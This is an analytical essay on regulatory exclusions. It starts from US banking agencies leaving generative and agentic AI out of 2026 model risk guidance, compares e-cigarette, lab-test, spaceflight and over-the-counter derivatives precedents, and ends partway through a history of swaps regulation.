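# Excluding the newest and most powerful systems from existing oversight

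## What it means to exclude a new technology from existing oversight

On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies of the United States replaced their guidance on model risk management, the practices a bank uses to test, monitor and control the models it bases decisions on. The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content, and agentic AI, which plans and takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. It still covers other kinds of AI and traditional statistical models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin's one-sentence explanation for the exclusion is that generative and agentic AI models "are novel and rapidly evolving".

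An exclusion is a decision that an existing set of rules does not apply to some product or activity. Governments make exclusions in laws, regulations and less visible policy choices. The bank agencies' reason is unusual because it amounts to admitting that they do not yet know what rules to write, rather than judging the technology safe or unimportant. That may be a good reason to wait, but it also puts the newest and often the most powerful systems outside guidance that still covers older and weaker ones. The general question is what happens to an activity while it is excluded, and what it takes to bring it under regulation later, which can be called its return.

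### Six ways to leave something out

The least conspicuous kind of exclusion occurs when a law's definitions do not cover the new technology. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco in 2009, the law named cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco. Anything else made from tobacco was covered only if the agency chose to "deem" it subject to the law. E-cigarettes therefore were not covered until FDA (2016) issued a rule deeming them and nearly every other tobacco product subject to the law.

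Congress can also pass a statutory exclusion, which declares that a law does not apply. The best-known example concerns over-the-counter derivatives, which are privately agreed contracts between two parties whose value depends on a price, rate or event. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, explains that a 2000 law "excluded" these contracts from the main derivatives statute if they were based on financial products and both sides were institutions, businesses or wealthy individuals. The same law created a separate class of "exempt" contracts for metals and energy, which were free from most of the statute but still subject to the rules against fraud and manipulation.

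An agency exemption comes from the regulator instead of the legislature. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, exempted many swaps (contracts to exchange one stream of payments for another) as long as they met certain conditions, such as not being traded on an exchange. The CFTC did not decide whether swaps were legally futures, and so whether its rules had covered them in the first place. *Commodity Exchange Act Issues Remain*, from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced some of the market's remaining legal risk to that open question.

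Under enforcement discretion, an agency still claims authority but chooses not to use it. The FDA long took this approach to laboratory-developed tests, which are diagnostic tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. It regarded them as medical devices but generally did not enforce the device rules against them. It set out to end that policy in 2024 with *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests*. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, distinguishes excusing a firm in advance from declining to pursue it after a violation. A standing policy like the FDA's does not fit neatly into either category, because laboratories could plan around it. Outsiders who dislike such a policy have little recourse because, as ACUS notes, courts have presumed since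 the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* that they may not review an agency's refusal to bring an enforcement action.

Congress sometimes bars an agency, for a set period, from writing rules. Such a ban has covered commercial human spaceflight since 2004. Until January 1, 2028, the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* allows the government to restrict a spacecraft's design or operation to protect the people aboard only if a feature or practice has already seriously injured or killed someone on a commercial flight, or has contributed to a dangerously close call.

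The last form is a threshold. The April bank guidance also has one. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. A compute threshold works the same way but measures the computation used to train an AI model instead of assets. Thresholds usually exempt smaller banks or models and cover larger ones, so they tend to work against excluding the newest and most powerful systems. A compute threshold can still miss a powerful system if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation.

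The form of an exclusion largely determines who can undo it. The 2009 law let the FDA bring e-cigarettes under its oversight by itself, though doing so still took seven years. Only Congress can repeal a statutory exclusion. A ban on rulemaking expires on a set date unless Congress renews it, as it has done several times for spaceflight. Enforcement discretion is not reliably the easiest form to end, even though the agency need only start enforcing, because a court may rule that it lacks the authority. In 2025 a federal court in Texas found that the FDA's rule on laboratory tests exceeded the agency's authority, and the FDA did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), a notice from a health care association that had opposed the rule.

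### Excluded and unregulated

A technology excluded from one framework can still be subject to general duties, though people often call it "unregulated." Generative AI at banks is an example. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes it, but a footnote leaves each bank to govern tools outside the document through its ordinary risk management. Another footnote preserves supervisors' power to act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. Supervisors do not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, so the exclusion withheld advice on generative AI without changing banks' underlying legal duties.

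Human spaceflight is a similar case with higher stakes. The FAA, the federal aviation regulator, licenses launches and reentries. The ban does not affect its power to protect the public, but, with narrow exceptions, it bars the agency from regulating what FAA's *Human Space Flight* calls "the safety of individuals on board". Companies must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

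Gaps where no rule applies at all are harder to find than people often assume. The period between launch and reentry comes close. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* points out that the FAA has no authority over that part of a flight, including time in orbit. This is a gap in one agency's authority, and other laws may still cover some of what happens there. Such gaps can open without anyone deciding to create them, and then there is no stated reason to re-examine and no set date for a review.

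Some rules exist on paper but go unenforced, as happened with swaps in the 1980s. Jickling observes that a plain reading of the statute put them under the CFTC, but the agency did not act. This was more unsettling for the industry than having no rule, because a court could have declared the contracts illegal at any time, and trillions of dollars' worth might have become void. Even after the 1993 exemption, which preserved some of the CFTC's enforcement power, its chairman William Rainer complained that the agency could not in practice use that power without making the legal uncertainty worse.

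The same activity can move from one of these conditions to another. The law on swaps went from unenforced to partly waived to largely inapplicable in about two decades. An agency can also misjudge which condition applies. The FDA believed that its rules covered laboratory tests and that it was choosing not to enforce them. When it tried to apply the rules to these tests generally, a court held that Congress had never given it the authority.

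### What to ask of an exclusion

Exclusions are often meant to help an activity grow. The Congressional Research Service describes the spaceflight ban as a way to let a "nascent" industry develop with fewer burdens. But growth also makes an exclusion harder to end, because every year adds firms, customers and products that a new rule would disturb. By 2016 the FDA faced a market full of e-cigarettes that had never gone through premarket review, the examination of a product before it may be sold. It gave manufacturers time to apply and expected many of them to keep selling in the meantime. Some commenters feared that the products would stay on the market indefinitely without scientific review. It is hard to tell how much of any such growth the exclusion caused, since a popular product might have spread under the rules as well.

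Rules generally require firms to give regulators information, so excluding a technology tends to cut off information that could help regulators see risk building up. An agency that excludes a technology because it does not understand it can therefore lose its best way of learning about it. The 2016 tobacco rule, for example, required e-cigarette makers to register their factories, list their ingredients and report harmful constituents. The FDA expected to learn from this how many manufacturers there were and where they were located.

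That loss is at least partly avoidable. The spaceflight law required regular reports to Congress on the industry's voluntary safety standards and an independent review of whether industry and government were ready for a framework that might include regulation. Both were ways to find out when the ban should end. However, the law also makes an injury or a near miss the main trigger for new design rules before 2028, so the most important evidence comes after something has gone wrong.

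Several things indicate how hard it was to bring an excluded technology back under oversight: whether anyone set an end date or a condition for review, whether the regulator could act alone or needed a legislature, whether it took a disaster to prompt action, and how much of the activity stayed outside afterwards. ACUS advises agencies to announce how long an exemption will last, even if the answer is "indefinitely". The April bank guidance sets no end date for its exclusion. The agencies said only that they planned to ask for public information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

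### The cases and what is missing from them

Over-the-counter derivatives have the fullest record, from early uncertainty through exclusion and growth to a financial crisis and new regulation. Four other American cases each show one part of the process more clearly. E-cigarette use spread while rules were still being prepared, and an attempt to bring laboratory tests back under oversight failed in court. Congress renewed a ban on rules for human spaceflight and repealed one for model aircraft.

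These cases are not a fair sample of exclusions. They are easy to study because something went wrong or somebody sued, and investigators and lawyers then produced thousands of pages. Exclusions that did no harm leave few records. One example is in the 2016 tobacco rule, where the FDA left out accessories of newly covered products, including ashtrays, hookah tongs and cigar clips, because it expected them to have little direct effect on public health. Another little-remembered example is in the 2000 derivatives law, which allowed futures exchanges to open two new kinds of lightly regulated market. Jickling found that by early 2003 they had opened neither.

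The cases show how an exclusion can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens. A reader who generalized from them would probably overrate the danger of exclusion. Spaceflight and model aircraft correct for this a little, since neither produced anything like a financial crisis. The benefits of exclusion are also hard to see in the record. AABB argued that the FDA's rule on laboratory tests could have stifled innovation and compromised patient care. Whether or not AABB was right, people don't open an inquiry when a useful test reaches patients because no rule prevented it.

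Most of these exclusions had little to do with newness. The officials who recommended the derivatives exclusion in 1999 wanted legal certainty and lower systemic risk (the risk that one failure spreads through the financial system), according to the Treasury Department's *President's Working Group on Financial Markets Releases Over-the-Counter Derivatives Report*. They also thought that sophisticated parties needed less protection and that financial prices were hard to manipulate. The 2009 tobacco law left out cigars and pipe tobacco as well as e-cigarettes, so it cannot have been separating products by novelty. The FDA's restraint over laboratory tests developed around small-scale testing within single laboratories, and model aircraft were a decades-old hobby when Congress shielded them. Among the historical cases, only the human spaceflight exclusion rests on the argument that the bank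 agencies used in 2026. The other cases are useful for showing what can follow when a technology like frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is excluded, but they are much weaker evidence about whether novelty is a good reason to exclude it.

A technology's novelty does not reliably lead regulators to exclude it from oversight. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US government's official term for AI since that autumn. OCC (2026) again describes the technology as novel and fast-changing, but this time the agency responded with a "living document" that it intends to update regularly. The step was modest. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for the banks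 themselves.

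## The case for waiting, and the conditions under which it holds

The case for waiting is much stronger than the bank agencies' one-sentence explanation. Old rules may fit a new technology badly, and rules written early may be hard to correct. Regulation may also push firms to take their business abroad, and officials who wait may come to understand the technology better.

### Reasons to hold off

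*A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the Clinton White House's July 1997 policy on internet commerce, warned against assuming that sixty years of rules for telecommunications, radio and television would fit the internet. For example, governments had long restricted what broadcasters could air, but the White House expected filtering software to let parents block whatever they did not want their children to see. If the software worked, broadcast-style content rules would be unnecessary. When old rules fit a new technology badly, that is a better reason to write different rules than to have none.

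The White House also expected new rules, especially those specific to one technology, to be out of date by the time governments enacted them. This matters more because legislators are generally slow to fix their mistakes. *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (Romano, 2014) gives examples from American business law. Congress took eleven years to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery, eight years to spare the smallest companies one costly audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and decades to repeal the separation of commercial from investment banking. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, blames the number of points at which someone can block a bill. Rules also gain defenders, so the White House wanted a quick international agreement to keep the internet free of tariffs, before "vested interests form to protect those tariffs".

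This argument counts equally against statutory exclusions, which are just as hard to repeal and acquire defenders too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also observes that early governance choices can create lasting path dependencies, but it concludes that policymakers should take great care over early design.

The fear that activity will move abroad is common in debates about AI. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Adam Thierer (2025), who works at a think tank that promotes free markets, quotes the chairman of a House committee as worrying that if the United States regulates too much, "industry moves somewhere else". The threat's credibility depends on what triggers the rule. If a rule covers everything sold in a market, a firm cannot escape it by moving its offices. In *AI at a Crossroads*, his testimony to the House that September, Thierer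 complains that companies across the country will have to comply with whatever the most aggressive large state demands, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can easily leave. The threat is more credible when a rule applies to work done in a particular place, such as developing a model, or to a private contract that two banks could sign almost anywhere.

The remaining argument is that waiting brings knowledge, which is a reason to wait for a while and then decide. The White House made this argument about electronic payments in 1997. It said the field was changing so fast that policy could hardly be "both timely and appropriate", so it preferred to monitor experiments case by case. It added that government might later have to act to keep payment systems sound and protect consumers. Thierer proposes a similar "learning period moratorium" for AI, which would block certain new federal,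 state and local rules for a limited time while existing laws continued to apply. He expects it to give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and to give officials time to work out which problems deserve regulation.

### Internet commerce as the success story

People who favor waiting usually cite the internet. President Clinton directed every department to follow the principles of his administration's framework for electronic commerce, the first of which was that the private sector should lead (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). In 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which kept states and cities from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on online commerce. The White House had guessed that internet commerce might reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. Thierer, who credits Congress with letting digital technology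 be "born free", cites government figures showing that by 2022 the American digital economy accounted for $2.6 trillion of value added, a tenth of GDP, and 8.9 million jobs.

Those figures show how big the digital economy became, but not how much of it came from light regulation. The White House acknowledged that the government had helped finance the internet's early development. Thierer's main comparison is with Europe, where he thinks heavy regulation devastated the digital sector. But Europe also has many languages and a different system of business finance, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules.

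It's also doubtful that this was a full exclusion. The framework mostly discouraged new rules, and the White House still wanted government to act against fraud, protect copyright and support uniform contract law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforced its general ban on deceptive practices online. In one case it accused the operator of a "Young Investors" website of falsely telling children that their survey answers would stay anonymous. So the internet's growth is better evidence for relying on general law than for exempting a new product from existing rules.

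Defenders of waiting tend to leave out what happened with online privacy. The White House preferred to let industry regulate itself and promised to "reevaluate this policy" if that failed. The FTC then checked the results, as an authority that chooses to wait should. In 1998 it found that 92% of a random sample of commercial websites collected personal information, while 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. It gave the industry more time, and did so again in 1999. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reported that nearly all sites in its next survey collected personal information. Only 20% of those in the random sample met, even in part, four basic standards: telling people about the collection, giving them a choice, letting them see their data and keeping it secure. The figure was 42% among the busiest sites.

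A majority of the commissioners concluded that self-regulation was not enough and asked Congress for a law. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and its reversal on self-regulation unwarranted. Swindle had evidence of progress, since 88% of the random sample now posted at least one privacy disclosure.

Congress did not pass the general law. In June 2026 a House panel was still arguing over a draft, which its Republican backers promoted as an alternative to Europe's regulations, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). By then there were nearly two dozen state laws, and Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* described a federal standard as "long-elusive". By contrast, Congress enacted a law on websites' collection of children's data just four months after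 the FTC asked for one, according to an FTC account of its 1998 findings. The FTC had gathered the evidence in both cases. The children's law was narrower and probably harder to oppose, while a general law would have affected almost every commercial site. The FTC learned a lot by waiting, but it needed Congress to write the general rules it wanted.

### The Collingridge dilemma and option value

The privacy story fits a pattern that David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily, but they can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time they can, the technology is often so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to reverse and correct, and keeping the technology controllable as it spreads. He did not think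 better forecasting would solve the problem.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the same problem in AI policy, where acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Economists had already worked out when delay is worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working separately that year, studied choices such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A planner who preserves it can still develop it later, but nobody can restore it after development. If the planner expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has extra value, because the planner can use the new information. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis calls this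 quasi-option value and defines it as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible and the planner has a chance to learn more by waiting.

Regulation causes losses that can't be recovered, such as money spent on compliance systems or a company that never opened. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) lists sunk investments beside global warming and damaged ecosystems as irreversible changes. Option value favors waiting to regulate if those losses are the main concern, but it favors regulating now if the main concern is that a product will spread until nobody can control it. In the wilderness case, the developer was the one who waited. Someone who cites option value to defend an exclusion therefore has to show that the rules would be harder to undo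 than the activity.

### A worked example

Suppose that applying existing rules to a new activity now would cost 20, in any unit, and would prevent all harm. There is a 30% chance that the activity is harmful. If it turns out to be harmless, waiting costs nothing. If it is harmful, waiting costs 15 in damage before the authority acts, plus an amount R to fit the rules to an activity that has already grown. R is the cost of return. On average, then:

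cost of waiting = 0.3 × (15 + R)

With R at 25, waiting has an expected cost of 12, which is 8 less than paying 20 now. Waiting gives the authority a 70% chance of saving the whole 20, which is worth 14, and a 30% chance of paying 40 instead of 20, which is an expected loss of 6.

With R at 100, waiting costs 34.5 and is clearly worse. The two choices are equal when R is about 51.7, just over double the original 25. If the cost of return doubles while an authority waits, waiting therefore loses nearly all of its advantage.

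Now suppose nobody has to report anything, and the authority discovers the harm only through a crisis that costs 200 instead of 15. Even with R at 25, waiting costs 67.5.

| How the authority finds the harm | Cost of return (R) | Average cost of waiting | Cost of applying the rules now |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early, by monitoring | 25 | 12 | 20 |
| Early, by monitoring | 100 | 34.5 | 20 |
| Through a crisis | 25 | 67.5 | 20 |

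In the crisis case, making return easier does not justify waiting, because waiting would still mean a loss of 60 even if return added nothing to it. Good enough information would justify waiting. With R at 25, the authority would need about an 86% chance of catching the harm early for waiting to be better than applying the rules now.

The 30% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for a new technology. But with good monitoring and R at 25, waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of harm is below 50%, so an authority can be quite wrong about the odds and still be right to wait. If only a crisis will reveal the harm, the limit falls to about 9%.

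### Learning while waiting, and keeping return affordable

Waiting therefore makes sense under two conditions. The authority must learn while it waits, and the difficulty of returning the systems to oversight must not grow faster than its knowledge. Learning is often worth paying for. In the example with R at 25, the authority could spend up to 8 on monitoring and still do better than by applying the rules at once. The second condition is harder to check, because the difficulty rises gradually and nobody reports the increase to the authority. Collingridge attributed the inflexibility of mature technologies to entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale. Another year of waiting is worthwhile only if the authority expects to learn enough to justify both the extra harm and the extra difficulty.

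Thierer has long defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new things without prior approval while the law deals with harms as they appear. He would say that the first condition is mostly met, because consumer protection law, civil rights law, product recalls and the courts all continue to operate. This is a good answer for harms that are visible and easy to trace, since complaints and lawsuits produce information, but it's much less convincing for harms that build up unseen and arrive all at once. His April 2025 proposal for a moratorium includes no duty on firms to report anything, but his September testimony leaves room for federal transparency requirements and would have a federal AI standards center oversee the safety of frontier models.

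One of his precedents for a learning period, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, is also awkward because Congress made it permanent in 2016, eighteen years after passing it. Congress may have learned that the ban was a good idea, but a temporary measure can also become permanent because the people who benefit from it are well organized by the time it comes up for renewal.

Romano is as worried as Thierer about bad rules, but her remedy is to make them temporary. She argues that Congress writes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong, and adopts proposals that already existed. The laws then stay in place because they are so hard to repeal. In a postscript, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she calls the result a one-way ratchet. She wants such laws to expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. An independent panel would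 first review each law against criteria written into it, and Congress would then have to vote on renewal. She also wants regulators to have the power to grant waivers and run small experiments.

This weakens the case for waiting, even though it comes from a critic of regulation. Suppose that in the worked example a temporary rule lets firms recover half of the 20 if the activity proves harmless. Applying the rule now then costs 13 on average, and waiting is better only if R is below about 28. Romano's account of crises also counts against any exclusion that lasts until something goes wrong, because the authority will then write its rules in the conditions that she thinks produce the worst rules.

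AI policy in 2026 is a mild example. Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026) reported that in March Thierer saw the administration's new framework as evidence of a "try-first" approach. By late May, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) complained that the administration seemed to be retreating and that some officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug".

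The law professor John Coffee objects that financial firms would capture the reviews Romano wants, and that agencies fix most flaws in crisis laws anyway. She replies that unions, pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby on the other side, and that hearings in Congress are easier for the public to follow than agency rulemaking. Her evidence that reviews work is modest support for using them on something as complicated as financial law. It comes mainly from the 1970s, when thirty-five state legislatures adopted reviews for government agencies. The states abolished some agencies, though no major ones, and improved others. By 1990 many states had lost enthusiasm because the reviews took so much time and money.

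Coffee's worry about capture applies less to a temporary exclusion than to a temporary rule. An industry can get rid of a temporary rule just by blocking its renewal, but it has to win a vote to keep an exclusion that is about to expire.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein comes closest to stating when waiting is too dangerous. He does not support every form of precaution, but in *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts the weak version, that a lack of decisive evidence should not be a reason to refuse to regulate. He also thinks people use the word "irreversible" too loosely. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backward. The label matters when a precaution would keep future choices open, or when the thing lost is unique.

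*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) recommends buying an "option" against irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, that is, paying something now to keep the ability to prevent them later. A duty to register and report, like the one FDA imposed on e-cigarette makers in 2016, could be part of that option. It costs far less than full regulation and also supports the learning that Thierer says he wants. The main disagreement is over who should bear that cost before anyone has proved harm.

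Sunstein adds a separate principle that catastrophes justify special precautions against the worst case. Even simple averages give catastrophes a lot of weight. In the worked example, the average loss from a 1% chance of losing 2,000 equals the cost of applying the rules now. Thierer fairly replies that anyone can justify any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. Officials therefore need some evidence of how likely the disaster is, and they probably won't have much if they exempted the industry from reporting.

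## How over-the-counter derivatives were excluded, 1974 to 2000

The United States took about 25 years to exclude over-the-counter derivatives from its main derivatives law, and for most of that time nobody could be sure the contracts were legal. Most were based on interest rates, and the simplest kind is the interest-rate swap.

Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at a variable rate and worries that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a bank 6% a year on $10 million, and the bank agrees to pay it the market rate on the same sum. If the market rate rises to 8%, the company pays its lender $800,000 but collects a net $200,000 from the bank, so its total cost is $600,000. If the rate falls to 4%, it pays the lender $400,000 and the bank $200,000, for the same total. The swap has fixed the company's rate at 6%. The $10 million is the swap's notional amount, which the two sides use only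 to calculate payments and never exchange.

A company can protect itself against rising interest rates on a loan by entering a swap with a bank, or get much the same protection by selling interest-rate futures on an exchange. Brooksley Born, who then chaired the CFTC, compared the two in her *Testimony Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998). On an exchange, a clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and takes on the risk that either will default. With a swap, the company has to trust the bank to pay, but it can match the amounts and dates to its own loan.

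This resemblance to futures caused the legal trouble because the Commodity Exchange Act required futures to trade on CFTC-regulated exchanges. A future sold anywhere else was generally illegal unless an exception covered it. The losing side of a swap therefore had a motive to ask a court to void it. In the example, that was the bank when rates were at 8% and the company when they were at 4%.

### From the Treasury Amendment to the 1993 exemptions

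In 1974 Congress created the CFTC and widened the legal meaning of "commodity" from a list of specific products to almost anything people might trade futures on. The Treasury feared that this would bring the dealers' markets in government bonds and foreign currency under the new agency. At its request, Congress added the Treasury Amendment, which excluded those instruments and a few others unless they were sold for future delivery on a "board of trade". The Treasury argued that the traders were professionals and the markets already worked well.

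Congress did not have swaps in mind when it wrote the 1974 list. The first large swap came in 1981, when IBM and the World Bank exchanged currency payments, according to political scientist Erin Lockwood's *From bombs to boons* (2020), a study of how officials' view of derivatives changed. Interest-rate swaps, which soon followed, were not on the list.

The CFTC's inaction was probably related to who sold over-the-counter derivatives. According to Jickling's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2003), the main dealers were banks and securities firms rather than the futures brokers whom the CFTC supervised. Bank regulators may have welcomed a new source of income for banks that had done badly in ordinary lending. Securities firms tended to run their swaps business through affiliates over which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had very little authority.

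The CFTC first addressed the problem in a July 1989 policy statement. It said that most swaps had elements of futures or options but were "not appropriately regulated as such", and it offered a safe harbor to swaps that met five conditions. The parties had to tailor the terms individually, use the swap in their line of business and not market it to the public. They could not use a clearing organization or margin system, or cancel positions as exchange traders do.

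The policy statement was weak because the CFTC had no power at the time to exempt a futures contract from the exchange-trading rule. It could decline to regulate swaps, but it couldn't stop a court from deciding that a swap was an illegal future. The risk became clear in 1990, when a federal court in New York held that certain contracts for Brent crude oil were futures.

The Futures Trading Practices Act of 1992 gave the CFTC a new power to exempt a class of contracts if the exemption was in the public interest, covered only "appropriate persons" and did not interfere with the regulation of exchanges. The negotiators who wrote the final bill made clear that the agency could do this without first deciding whether the contracts were futures. The law also protected exempted contracts from state gambling laws.

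The CFTC used this power for its swaps exemption of January 1993, which it backdated to October 1974. It kept its rules against fraud and manipulation and set four conditions:

- Both parties had to be institutions, businesses of a certain size, governments or wealthy individuals.
- The contract could not be one of a class of interchangeable contracts with standard economic terms.
- Each party's creditworthiness had to matter to the deal.
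- The parties could not trade the swap on an exchange or anything like one.

In April it added a separate exemption for energy contracts between firms in the energy business.

The CFTC wrote the conditions partly to prevent an unregulated exchange from developing under the exemption. But the conditions also meant that swaps were on the safest legal ground if dealers did not use a clearinghouse, one of the main financial safeguards in futures markets. The agency acknowledged that clearing could benefit the public and invited anyone who wanted to set up a clearinghouse to apply for a further exemption.

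The 1992 law also left the CFTC unable to waive a ban on futures on individual companies' securities, which Congress had passed in the early 1980s as part of a settlement between the CFTC and the SEC. Swaps linked to a company's shares or debt, including credit default swaps, therefore depended on the weaker 1989 policy statement. In a credit default swap, the seller receives a regular fee and pays the buyer if a borrower or security defaults. If the CFTC ever established that swaps were futures, it might make these contracts illegal and have no power to exempt them.

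### The warnings of the early 1990s

The lawyers worried about whether swaps were enforceable, and some officials about what would happen if a big dealer failed. In 1992 Gerald Corrigan, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told a meeting of bankers, "I hope this sounds like a warning, because it is." He said he had trouble seeing why so many borrowers needed to exchange fixed rates for variable ones, and he suspected that some were using swaps for riskier purposes.

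In 1994 the GAO warned in more detail that a handful of large dealers had such close global links that if one suddenly failed or stopped trading, markets could seize up and the losses could reach federally insured banks. Lockwood quotes its finding that "no comprehensive industry or federal regulatory requirements existed" to ensure that dealers managed their risks well. The GAO also expected newcomers to enter the market with less knowledge or more willingness to take risks. Still, it placed the primary responsibility for managing risk on companies' boards and senior managers, and it wanted to leave the industry room to innovate.

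The industry had already given its answer in 1993, when the Group of Thirty, an international body of senior financiers and officials, published a study by market participants. They argued that derivatives carried the same kinds of risk as ordinary banking and that firms should manage those risks themselves. Corrigan came to agree. In 1994, by then an executive at Goldman Sachs, he told a House subcommittee that the risk was far lower than before because firms had improved their controls. Six large dealers agreed to voluntary standards in 1995.

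Losses on derivatives continued. Procter & Gamble and Gibson Greetings lost heavily on swaps, and Orange County, California, went bankrupt after losing about $1.5 billion. Officials mostly blamed fraud, poor disclosure or "rogue" traders. In 1997 the GAO counted 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives, and in 58% of them somebody had raised concerns about how dealers sold the products. These findings are evidence of trouble between dealers and customers, but they offer little evidence about the danger the GAO had described in 1994, that one firm's failure would bring down others.

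### Brooksley Born's questions

On May 7, 1998, the CFTC issued a "concept release", a request for comments that an agency makes before proposing a rule. The release, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), contained dozens of numbered questions. The CFTC asked whether dealers should have to register or merely notify the agency of their activities, and whether they needed minimum capital or whether disclosure or credit ratings could serve the same purpose. It also asked how it should oversee a clearinghouse for swaps. Some of the questions were about loosening the rules, such as whether to extend the exemption to standardized contracts.

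The CFTC also asked more basic questions about how much of the market was hedging and how much was speculation, how traders learned the prices of swaps, and whether anyone could use swaps to manipulate commodity prices. Five years after exempting swaps, it had to ask the industry for this information because the exemption had freed dealers from registration and from most of the other duties through which the agency learned about futures.

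The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind". Existing exemptions would stay in force, and any new restriction would need another round of public comment and apply only going forward. The CFTC expected to defer to other regulators where their rules were adequate.

Opposition began before the release was published. Lawrence Summers, then a senior Treasury official, reportedly called Born and said that he had 13 bankers in his office and that going ahead would cause the worst financial crisis since World War II. This account comes from Lincoln (2012), *Unregulated Derivatives Trading Fueled the Lending Frenzy*, a chapter from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors stricter regulation. On the day of the release, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt issued a joint statement through the Treasury's Office of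 Public Affairs (1998). They expressed "grave concerns", questioned whether the CFTC had authority in this area, and said they were prepared to seek legislation.

The worry about legal uncertainty had some basis. According to Jickling, by 2000 the market in financial swaps met only the first of the four conditions set in 1993, which limited who could take part. Many contracts had become standard products that firms traded like any other financial instrument. An inquiry into whether swaps still qualified for the exemption might well have found that many did not, and anyone losing money on a swap could have used that finding in court. A promise by the CFTC not to change the status of any contract would not have bound a judge. Reopening the subject was risky because the CFTC had avoided deciding in 1993 whether swaps were futures.

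Born replied to her critics before a House committee in July. CFTC staff had looked for signs that the release had disrupted the market and found none. She did not believe that a multitrillion-dollar market was so fragile that "mere governmental examination of it will cause dislocation". The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC were now trying to stop the CFTC from revisiting its exemptions. Born quoted the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brings together the heads of those three agencies and the CFTC, and which had told Congress in 1994 that the CFTC could always reevaluate its exemptions and add conditions.

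The House bill under discussion, H.R. 4062, would have required the Treasury secretary's approval before the CFTC could even propose a rule on swaps. Born warned that nobody would then be able to act in an emergency in the part of the market that only the CFTC covered. She also quoted Greenspan, who had said on May 7, the day of the joint statement, that the market had grown up in unusually prosperous times and that nobody would fully know how vulnerable it was "until we have it really tested".

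In September, while the CFTC was still accepting comments, a financial crisis in Russia upset markets around the world and Long-Term Capital Management came close to collapse. It was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for large investors. By Lincoln's account, it had used $2.2 billion of capital to build up $1.25 trillion in derivatives. The larger figure is presumably the notional amount, so the money at risk was much smaller, but still far more than the fund could afford to lose. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that the fund's failure would spread losses to other firms, so it brought together a group of banks, which put in $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

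This was close to what the GAO had warned about, although the failing firm was a customer of the dealers rather than a dealer. Born told Congress that it should be a "wake-up call" about unknown risks. Greenspan concluded instead that a varied financial system could absorb a shock. Both readings were possible, since the rescue worked and private banks paid for it. But officials had to arrange it in a hurry, which weakens the case for knowing less about the market.

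Congress sided with Greenspan. At the request of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC, it used a large spending law that autumn to restrict the CFTC's power to make rules on swaps until March 30, 1999, and to freeze their legal status. These restrictions were shorter than the ban in H.R. 4062, which would have lasted at least until Congress next reauthorized the agency. But before they expired, Born announced in January 1999 that she would leave, and by then Congress had asked the Working Group to work out a policy.

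### The 1999 report and the 2000 act

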